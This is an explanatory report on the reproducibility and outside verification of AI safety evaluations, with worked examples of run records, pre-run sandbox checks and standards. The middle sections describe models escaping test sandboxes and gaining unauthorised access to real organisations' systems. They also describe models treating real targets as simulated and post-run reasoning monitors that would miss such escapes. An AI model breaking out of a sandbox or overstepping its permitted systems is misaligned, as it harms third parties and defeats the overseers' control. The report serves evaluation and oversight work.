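Stein-Perlman also argues that the companies' elicitation is too weak and that they disclose too little for outsiders to see how weak it is. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, though it had scored 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but, according to Stein-Perlman, didn't explain the difference. Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow for several attempts. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples because the public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. They show that poor elicitation occurs but not how common it is.

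None of the companies replied in the comments under his post. One reader defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can do well on them and still have limited practical use. The reader agreed that Anthropic should explain its reasoning better.

Anthropic addressed part of this criticism in its later reports. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic could easily rule out that a model could automate an entry-level researcher's job if it scored below certain benchmark thresholds, but this model had roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore also relied on staff impressions and a survey of 18 employees, none of whom believed that the model could do the job. Readers may find this evidence weak, but they can see what Anthropic based its conclusion on.

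### Statements that were wrong

Anthropic puts a changelog at the front of its system cards, so its mistakes are easier to study than those of a developer who corrects a report without saying so. It has corrected descriptions of what it did, in addition to the scores it corrected after reviewing transcripts.

In the first version of the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize. It later corrected this statement, because it had mixed the public training and test puzzles, split them again, and trained on material from both original sets. The first version also included a chart of scores on the public test puzzles, which readers would have taken as evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar puzzles, although some of those test puzzles were in the training data.

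On 24 November 2025, Anthropic corrected the statement and replaced the chart with scores on a semi-private set, which it had not trained on. Rerunning the test on the public puzzles would not have revealed the mistake, because the same model would have got much the same score.

On 6 February 2026, Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 system card by changing every mention of "OSWorld", a test of computer use, to "OSWorld-Verified", the name of a revised version. The changelog lists no change to the score. Anyone who relied on the old label to reproduce the result would have run a different version of the test and might have blamed their own set-up for any difference in scores. The Opus 4.5 card has a section headed "OSWorld", so anyone comparing the two models must first find out which version Anthropic used for each.

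Companies can also misstate their own commitments. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that would "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's abilities. The Opus 4.6 card initially described this commitment as covering all future models that exceed those abilities. On 10 February, Anthropic added the word "frontier" to match the original commitment, but the corrected sentence still lacks "clearly", which could determine whether a slightly better model gets a report.

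A company's stated practice can differ from what its software does. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 card to clarify that it still avoids training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Training on this reasoning could teach a model to hide it from evaluators. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that misconfigured software had caused a fraction of the company's training runs to use the chain of thought. It doesn't name the affected models, so the statement about Opus 4.5 may be correct. Such a statement is reliable only if someone has checked the training runs as well as the policy.

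### Instructions that stopped working

A documented procedure can stop working when the software it relies on changes. Version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python library replaced the commands that programs used to query a model. Of the 27 repositories in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, 21 used this library. Four of those used the old commands without specifying a version, so anyone who installs the newest version gets an error. Two others mixed old and new commands, so no single version could run all their code.

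One tester repaired such faults by rewriting the commands with the help of OpenAI's guide, while the other wrote adapter code or changed the library itself. Both ended up with working code that differed from the published version. If each had published a safety score, both would have named the same benchmark, and readers wouldn't have known that the code differed. The study didn't test whether the repairs changed any scores.

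No repair can make a study reproducible once the provider has retired the model it used. Angermeir and colleagues found this problem in at least four of the 18 studies whose code and data had seemed complete.

By the team's count, 16 of the articles had an ACM badge for reusable materials, although its separate figures for the two conferences add up to 15. One year after reviewers awarded the badges, eight of these articles did not meet the requirements. Four had incomplete materials, three had code that didn't work, and one had insufficient instructions. Some of the eight may never have met the requirements, since a script that is missing now was probably missing when the reviewers looked. Siddiq and colleagues likewise found that badges often show that materials exist but don't guarantee that they run.

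An instruction such as "Run this command to reproduce the result" may no longer be true next month. Evaluators can avoid this by recording when and with what the command worked, as in "This command worked on 12 February 2026 with this container image and this model version." A later reader then also knows what to restore. The evaluator of the 200-task test can also schedule a monthly run of five tasks with a cheap model and publish the date of the last successful one. This would reveal a broken library or a retired grading model before a colleague discovers it.

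### A connection that nobody had meant to leave open

When two organisations share an evaluation, each may rely on the other to ensure that the setup matches its description. In 2026, Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find hidden text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did.

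Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular. Neither had noticed it. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. It counts these as three incidents because four of the runs affected the same organisation.

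OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident in Irregular's testing environment, in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. One of Anthropic's incidents also involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Irregular usually checks for such matches and blamed "human oversight" for missing this one, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

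Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This brought the total to seven runs. The July review had relied on AI agents to search for relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently.

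Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Anthropic found no other case of similar severity. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, is misleading because Anthropic already knew of all four incidents when it began the search.

The misunderstanding also made the tests hard to reproduce. An outsider who rebuilt an exercise from its prompt would have blocked internet access, so her models could not have reached any real systems. Her scores might also have been lower, because a model with internet access can look up tools and solutions.

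Anthropic later revised its explanation of the incidents. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had regularly described the internet as part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It had shown the outputs from Claude Mythos 5's run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the misconfiguration. The false statement in the prompt probably contributed, but a correct one might not have prevented every incident.

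Two other cases from the same summer looked similar but had different causes.

| Case | What the description stated | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | the model has no internet access | someone had left the connection open by mistake |
| UK AISI | which networks the model may attack, and several systems it may not | UK AISI had opened the connection on purpose, but hadn't explained how the model could use it |
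| OpenAI and Hugging Face | the test environment is isolated | models broke out through a previously unknown security flaw |

In the UK AISI case, instructions were left out. UK AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. It identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the intended limits, and it regards the missing instructions as a possible contributing cause. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the events and another developer's models for the rest.

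In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had isolated the test environment as intended, but its models escaped and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Better coordination between two organisations wouldn't have prevented this security failure.

### Testing the description before each run

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed. It also asks them to confirm that the tasks are solvable, tell the model what it may and may not access, and monitor each run in progress.

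A script can do much of this by treating each statement in the description as a claim to test. For the 200-task test, it could run these checks and refuse to start the run if one fails:

| Description | Check |
|---|---|
| The agent can reach only the mock services. | Try to reach a list of outside addresses from every machine in the sandbox. |
| The mailbox contains the invoice that the user mentions. | Load the fixtures for each task and search for the invoice. |
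| The harmful action is possible, and the graders recognise it. | Carry out a prepared harmful sequence and require a verdict of "harmful". |
| A refusal counts as safe. | Submit a prepared refusal and require a verdict of "safe". |
| The agent may give 30 replies. | Replace the model with a program that never stops calling tools, and count its replies. |
| All companies and accounts are fictional. | Look up every name and domain, and have a person review the matches. |

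Searching for invoices would have caught the four faulty tasks that the evaluator later had to exclude. Counting the replies of a program that never stops would have shown that the colleague's harness and the original counted steps differently. Discovering this by swapping components took thousands of attempts.

The network check has to cover every machine because the agent may move beyond the one where it starts. In the tests with Irregular, the machines that Claude accessed during the exercise had the open connection, so a check run only from Claude's starting point might have passed.

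Some tests need internet access. Irregular argues that without it, a simulated attack can be too unrealistic to show what a real attacker could do with the model. For these tests, the script has to check that the permitted sites work and that all others are unreachable, and the prompt has to state what the agent may use the permitted sites for.

Checking that tasks are solvable improves both the scores and the safety of the test. Anthropic observes that when the intended way to complete a task doesn't work, agents often look for other ways, which makes them more likely to leave the permitted area. Training environments also have broken tasks, just as the coding benchmarks that OpenAI audited did. When Anthropic paused changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration or opportunities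 to cheat.

Anthropic also recommends phrasing limits as instructions. If someone has left the internet connection open, "You do not have internet access" is false, but "You should not access the internet" still makes sense. The new wording may change how a model behaves, so an evaluator who adopts it should raise the task's version number.

The evaluator can go a step further and generate both the network rules and the sentence in the prompt from the same settings:

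```yaml
internet_access: false   # closes the network and adds the instruction
hosts_in_scope:          # opens these two and lists them in the prompt
  - mail.office.test
  - bank.office.test
```

If a contractor runs the sandbox, both organisations should use this file so that neither can change the network without also changing what the agent reads. The script still has to test the connection, because a firewall can fail to apply a setting or apply it incorrectly.

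### What such checks miss

A script tests only the routes its author thought of. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model got onto the internet with login details it had found during the task, and a simple attempt to open an outside page might not have revealed that route. Anthropic therefore asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This may uncover routes people overlooked, but failing to find a way out doesn't prove there is none. A list of known addresses also gives no protection against an unknown security flaw like the one in the Hugging Face case.

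The script also reflects the assumptions of whoever wrote it. A contractor who thinks that a test requires the internet will write a check that confirms the connection works and lets the run start. The organisation that writes the prompt should therefore write or at least approve the checks.

Conditions can change after the check. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone to alter a network rule or for a service to fail. Live monitoring partly addresses this risk. Anthropic has built a program that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But another type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it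 to treat the environment as simulated.

An agent may not stay within the permitted area for a whole run, even if the prompt states that area correctly. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of cases when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The model had already been working outside the exercise for some time before the restart points, so a clear limit at the start might work better than these figures suggest. Until someone tests that, evaluators shouldn't assume that one sentence in the prompt will still have its full effect after 30 hours.

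People can also overrule a check that works. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer than necessary. The harness should therefore require a name and a reason before starting a run after a failed check, and store both with the results.

Omissions are hard to catch automatically, because the script has no statement to test. The evaluator can find many of them by asking a colleague to run the package without help and write down every question, much as the two testers did for *Benchmark of Benchmarks*. Statements about events outside the sandbox need other evidence. The mistake about ARC-AGI-1 concerned the training data, so only someone with access to Anthropic's training records could have found it.

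## Run records and checking by outsiders

Checks before a run protect that run, but if someone finds a fault months later and asks whether it affected a published score, the evaluator can answer only from the records she kept. Outsiders need the same records because they have nothing else to check a figure such as "23% harmful" against.

### The record of the 200-task run

Suppose the evaluator made her run on 11 February 2026. The summary page of her run record could look like this, with the hashes shortened:

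```yaml
run_id: office-2026-02-11-01
started: 2026-02-11T09:02Z
finished: 2026-02-11T15:47Z
commit: 4e1b09c
uncommitted_changes: false
resolved_config: sha256:52ab...90f3
task_data: sha256:c81e...17d4
fixtures: sha256:0f6b...a2c8
image: sha256:7d0c...e41a
model_requested: example-model-2026-02-10
model_returned: example-model-2026-02-10
model_route: developer's own API
provider_safeguards: enabled, according to the provider
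network_policy: mail.office.test, bank.office.test
network_check_at_start: 0 of 25 outside addresses reachable
outside_connections_during_run: 0
transcripts: sha256:e904...3b71      # 204 attempts
grader_outputs: sha256:6d2f...88c0   # program 29, model 47
human_decisions: sha256:a17c...5e09  # includes 18 verdicts
errors: 4 mail-server timeouts, all restarted
result: 46 of 200 harmful
```

The harness can fill in nearly all of this automatically. The summary is short because each hash points to a larger file, which the evaluator stores with the summary.

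The record has 204 attempts for 200 tasks because the evaluator kept the four that crashed. It also shows how the graders' marks led to the total of 46 harmful tasks. The checking program and the grading model agreed on 29, and the evaluator marked 17 of the 18 disputed tasks as harmful. Her file of human decisions contains all 18 verdicts and her choice among the three versions of the instructions.

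Two fields in the run record rely on what the provider tells the evaluator. She can't see whether the provider's safeguards were on, so the record names the provider as the source of that information. She can't verify the model name in the provider's response either, but storing it next to the requested name can at least show that the provider redirected her to another version.

A run record needs three network fields, for the intended policy, the result of testing it and the actual traffic, because these can all differ. In the misconfigured tests of 2026, a record of the intended policy alone would have shown that the models had no internet access. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has since paused many evaluations that give models internet access and monitors web-search tests in real time. Evaluators who still allow internet access should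 store the traffic as well as monitor it.

She should never overwrite a record. When she excluded five faulty tasks on 12 February, she added a second record that refers to the first and gives the new result, 45 of 195. Anyone who saw the earlier figure can still find out where it came from.

### What existing tools store

Neither Inspect nor SimpleAudit produces this whole record by default. Gautam and colleagues, who used SimpleAudit for their Norwegian tests, say its output files contain transcripts, verdicts, scores, model identifiers and configuration metadata.

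| Field | Inspect's log | SimpleAudit's output |
|---|---|---|
| code version | commit and "dirty" flag | the release package fixes the code |
| configuration | yes, with default task arguments | yes |
| task data | name and location, no content hash | versioned file of scenarios |
| container image | sandbox type and settings | none; the tested model only converses |
| provider's safeguards | only if the evaluator adds them | not among the listed fields |
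| observed network access | only if the evaluator adds it | not among the listed fields |
| transcripts and verdicts | yes | yes |
| errors and dates | yes | not among the listed fields |
| human decisions | edits to scores and limits, with author and reason | not among the listed fields |

Inspect's log does not include a hash of the dataset, which is easy to overlook. The log can include the file name "tasks.json" and its folder, but both stay the same if someone rewords task 117. Inspect lets users attach their own metadata to a run, so a short launch script can add the data hashes, the image digest and the result of the network check.

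SimpleAudit has fewer gaps than the table shows, because Gautam and colleagues also released their code, fixed configurations, scenarios, raw output files and analysis scripts. Outsiders can regenerate the paper's results from that package. Anyone who runs their own test with the tool has to assemble such a package themselves.

SimpleAudit also has a second model play the user. A report of such a test needs to include the same fields for that model as for the tested model and the grader.

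Ordinary logs don't record decisions that people make before the harness starts. If an evaluator runs a test three times and deletes two of the logs, the remaining log still looks complete. The evaluator can make missing runs detectable by having the harness number every run and send each number to someone else before the first prompt.

### Finding the runs that a defect affected

On 11 May, three months after the run, an engineer finds a fault in the evaluator's harness. Whenever the harness restarted a crashed task, it did not apply the network rule to the new sandbox, so the agent could reach the internet. The check at the start of the run couldn't catch this because the first sandboxes had no internet access. By then, the evaluator's institute has run the test 60 times on various models.

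With complete records, the search takes an afternoon:

1. Git lists the commits that contain the fault and not its correction. Of the 60 records, 14 name one of them.
2. Nine of those 14 runs had at least one restart.
3. In three of the nine, the sandboxes made outside connections, in five attempts altogether.
4. The evaluator reads those five transcripts, marks the attempts as invalid and repeats them with the corrected harness.

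The February run, one of the nine, had four restarts, but its traffic log shows no outside connection, so its score remains valid. If two of a run's 200 attempts are invalid, the rate can change by at most one percentage point, and she can publish that range the day she finds the fault.

Without records, she has only the published scores and what people remember. She can't reliably identify the affected runs by date, because some colleagues may have used an older copy of the harness. If she kept only the final attempt at each task, she also can't tell which ones followed a restart, so she has to treat all 12,000 attempts as suspect.

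She could search the transcripts for outside addresses, much as Anthropic searched its own after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But Anthropic's first search missed one set of transcripts, and a program that the agent starts can connect to the internet without leaving an address in the transcript. If the institute has deleted the transcripts, it can only repeat the runs, but providers may have retired some of the models.

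A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, explains why such reconstructions fail in practice. Logs expire, the team that runs a test may not know which build it used, and another team may change a configuration without recording which jobs used the new version. Detailed traces can make reconstruction possible even after a chaotic event, as when Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the July attack.

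The search is harder when a contractor owns the sandbox. Irregular has said that its customers' disclosures went back to the same problem in one test scenario, so one customer's incident was a reason for others to check their runs. Yet a typical incident clause obliges a contractor to notify a customer only about that customer's own test. SC Media recommends three additions to contracts:

- The contractor keeps a dated record of every run, including the harness version, the effective network policy, the permitted targets and the model's safeguards.
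- It notifies a customer of any serious defect in a system that the customer's runs used, even if it found the defect during someone else's test.
- On request, it matches the customer's past runs against the faulty configuration and returns the list.

The SC Media column also calls for recording the "tenancy mode", meaning whether a run shared its infrastructure with other customers. It is an opinion piece, and nobody has measured how well such clauses work. The second demand seems the most valuable for the evaluator of the 200-task test, because she can't look for a defect she has never heard of.

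A record helps only with the components it covers. If the fault is in a firewall whose version nobody recorded, the evaluator has to rely on dates and machine names, which is a good reason to include both.

### What outsiders can check at each level of access

An outsider who wants to check the 23% can have anything from a PDF to a desk in the evaluator's office.

| Access | What the outsider can find | What remains hidden |
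|---|---|---|
| reads the report | errors in arithmetic, missing reasoning, conclusions that go beyond the evidence | whether the reported scores are right |
| rescores the transcripts | wrong verdicts, faulty tasks, the effect of exclusions | whether the evaluator withheld other attempts or runs |
| reruns the package | whether the result occurs again, and how it depends on settings | what happened in the original run |
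| watches the original run | discarded runs, restarts, changes made along the way | anything outside the period or systems that the outsider can see |

The levels of access complement each other, and more access isn't always more useful. A reader with the transcripts could find in an hour that task 42 is an ordinary refund, which someone who watched all 200 attempts scroll past might miss. If an evaluator made three complete runs and released only the one with the lowest rate, rescoring would confirm that rate exactly. A rerun might raise suspicion, but only an observer or a trustworthy log of all runs could show that she had left out the other two.

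Rerunning a safety test also lets an outsider check whether it can distinguish safer models from less safe ones. Gautam and colleagues ran SimpleAudit on ordinary models and on copies altered to stop refusing harmful requests. With their more reliable graders and user models, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored as safer than a randomly chosen run of the altered copy at least 89% of the time. If the 200-task test gave both kinds of model the same score, even a perfect record of the run wouldn't make it a useful measure of safety.

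METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports started close to the first level. In these reports, Anthropic uses its evidence to argue that a model's risk is acceptably low. For a 2025 pilot report, METR examined claims about Claude Opus 4, including that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks even when prompted to, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations. The public version of the report included much of the evidence, including results from tests of general capabilities and particular threats.

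Such a review can find a gap between the evidence and the conclusion, the main fault Stein-Perlman found in company reports. But a reviewer who works from reported scores has to take most of them on trust, and would be unlikely to notice a broken grader.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. OpenAI tested how Claude models handled conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, questions that invite made-up facts, and opportunities to scheme.

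Because each company used its own tasks, harness and graders, a difference between their findings could come from any part of the set-up. The exercise could reveal behaviour that the model's developer had overlooked, but neither company reproduced the other's published scores. OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models much better. The equivalent for the 200-task test would be a second institute testing the same model with 200 tasks of its own.

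### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR now has access similar to that of employees. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six people with company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits.

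Anthropic argues that embedded evaluators can examine information it won't publish, either because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. The evaluators can then publish reasoned conclusions without revealing the details. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. One clear difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, as Reuters notes, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

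Embedded evaluators would help reproducibility most with human decisions. They can be present when someone restarts a task, drops a snapshot or changes a threshold, and can ask why before anyone knows how the decision will affect the published result.

Publication rights decide how much of that reaches readers. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic now offers three levels:

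| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| first | narrowly defined investigations | needs Anthropic's approval |
| second | more information | no approval needed; Anthropic can require limited redactions |
| third | similar to an employee's | similar to the second level |

METR has the third level and can publicly dispute a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is therefore possible that Anthropic would have blocked a harsher review from SecureBio, but there is less reason to suspect this with METR's reports.

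The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the usual objection. An evaluator with a desk and a login may still learn little about a particular score. If nobody at the company recorded the four restarts, METR's staff would have to rely on people's memories, just as the company would. Six people also can't watch every run at a company that has stored hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they have to choose which runs to watch, and readers need to know how they chose.

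Evaluators turn access into evidence by examining specific records and publishing what they looked at, what they found and what they couldn't see. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR could also publish a list of the run records it inspected, with their hashes, so that another evaluator with access could start from the same files.

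An early dispute shows that outside findings can be useful without settling the question. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps by as much as 3. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, argues that Anthropic therefore couldn't be confident in its decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 stays below one of the company's autonomy thresholds. But the estimate concerned another internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in capability, and METR had tested an early relative of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model. Readers need to keep these three models apart to judge the dispute, and they can do so only because METR's report distinguished them.

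Outsiders can learn only so much from a run, even if they can observe all of it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are very informative about untested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents brings new sources of variation.

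### Test material that outsiders may not see

Evaluators keep some tasks secret so that they don't end up in training data, and others because they're hazardous, such as detailed questions about making a pathogen more contagious. Outsiders can't download these tasks, but they can still check some statements about them.

The evaluator can publish the content hash of a private task file before the run, so that outsiders can later check the released file against it. The hash reveals almost nothing about a long file. If the file is short, such as a one-line grading rule, an outsider could hash likely wordings until one matches. She prevents this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, then releasing the string with the rule.

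If an evaluator can never release all 200 of her tasks, she can hash each one separately, together with its own random string, and publish the list of hashes. A reviewer then picks 20 tasks at random, and she shows him only those. If ten of the 200 are faulty, his sample has a 66% chance of containing at least one. He has to choose after she publishes the list, because otherwise she could make sure that his 20 tasks were good.

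A matching hash proves that the file existed when she published the hash. It doesn't show that she used that file in the run or that the tasks are any good. She could also publish hashes of ten versions and later release only the most convenient one. To rule this out, she has to state in advance which hash belongs to which run.

A trusted third party can hold the secret material and vouch for the results. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme in which NIST, the US standards agency, tests models on data that is new to them, starting with models that process both images and text. Developers can't prepare for the exact questions, and the public has to trust NIST's judgement that they are sound.

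Private companies offer a similar arrangement. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, with a description of its methods, but keeps the test items private. In its test of attacks that seek help with chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers can compare the two figures but can't see whether the attacks suited one model better. A second reviewer with access to the items could check that, but sharing them with another party would increase the risk of a leak.

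**Signed execution in protected hardware.** Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using such hardware for safety tests when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other with their secrets. For the 200-task test, the procedure would go roughly like this:

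1. Both parties inspect the harness and agree on its hash.
2. The processor loads the harness into the protected area, computes its hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Each party checks the signature and the hash. The developer then sends encrypted weights and the evaluator sends encrypted tasks, which only the protected area can decrypt.
4. The harness runs the test and releases the score, together with a signed statement that contains the hashes of the code, weights and tasks.

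If the processor works as designed, its signature proves that the specified code processed the specified inputs and produced the reported score. Outsiders can check the signature without seeing the tasks or the model weights, so they don't have to trust the evaluator's account of the run. The developer never sees the tasks, and the evaluator never sees the weights.

Signing a run doesn't prove that its score is valid. A signed run would still have wrongly counted the refund in task 42 as harmful. Hiding the transcripts makes such errors harder to find, so a trusted reviewer should read a sample of them.

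A signature also covers only one run. The model in the section on reruns has a true rate of 30% on the 200 tasks. If its developer makes ten signed runs and publishes the lowest score, that score will be about 27.6% on average. A signed counter that numbers every run would expose this. Customers also need to check which weights are deployed, because the developer might submit one set for the test and deploy another. *Attestable Audits* aims to let users verify this, which requires the deployed model to run in protected hardware too.

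Finally, everyone has to trust the manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges this dependence and cites BadRAM, an attack that gets around the protection by making a memory module misreport its size. Agent tests are also harder to run this way, because the mailbox, the bank and the grading model must all run inside protected areas. If the grading model runs on an ordinary server, the signature can't show how it reached its verdicts.

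### What the standards ask for, and which are binding

Several documents now describe what evaluators should record or report. They differ most in their legal force.

| Document | Status | What it asks evaluators or developers to document |
|---|---|---|
| EU Safety & Security Chapter | voluntary to sign; a way to meet binding duties | evaluation methods and results, with random samples of inputs and outputs, in a report to the EU's AI Office |
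| NIST AI 800-2 | voluntary; published as a draft in January 2026 | practices for valid, transparent and reproducible benchmark tests |
| STREAM | voluntary standard from 2025 | what a chemical or biological test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result informed decisions |
| Anthropic's recommendations | a company's advice from November 2026 | test configurations, agreement between AI graders and human experts, statistical uncertainty |

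Only the EU chapter is backed by law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document adversarial testing. Developers who don't sign the chapter must show in some other way that they meet these duties. The White House accord of September 2026 includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but NPR describes the accord's steps as voluntary.

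NIST took comments on its draft until 31 March 2026 and intends the practices for voluntary adoption. The draft focuses on measuring what models can do, although many of its practices also apply to other properties. This leaves a gap in the guidance on testing how agents tend to behave, because NAAIMES excludes agent tests from its own document and refers readers to NIST's draft, among other texts, instead.

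STREAM has a narrower scope, but it calls for an explanation of how a result affected the developer's decision, which a run record can't supply. OpenAI's report on the o3 biology tests lacked that explanation.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers the design, running and reporting of safety tests. According to Ryan, Anthropic recommends documenting configurations so that others can independently reproduce the results. It wants developers to take three other steps first: defining what to measure before testing, validating AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. This order makes sense for a developer whose tests are still poor, since reproducing a bad test is of little use. An outsider would probably give documentation higher priority, because they can't check the other three steps without it.

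Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic has one AI model play the user in long conversations and fails the tested model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. The record of such a test has to contain more than the last reply, because an earlier reply could have caused the failure.

Anthropic gives more specific guidance to researchers who apply for its grants on user wellbeing. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, it asks them to release enough information, such as open code and data, for a third party to reproduce the results. It also suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with several turns, which the 200-task test would meet. Tests of dangerous capabilities can't follow the advice on open data without spreading hazardous material, so outsiders would have to rely on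 the hashes, reviewers and signed runs instead.

The EU chapter comes closest to giving an outside authority raw evidence. Signatories include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in their report to the AI Office, which can request more. Five samples can miss all of an agent's harmful behavior. If the evaluator of the 200-task test drew five transcripts at random, there would be a 27% chance that none came from the 46 harmful tasks.
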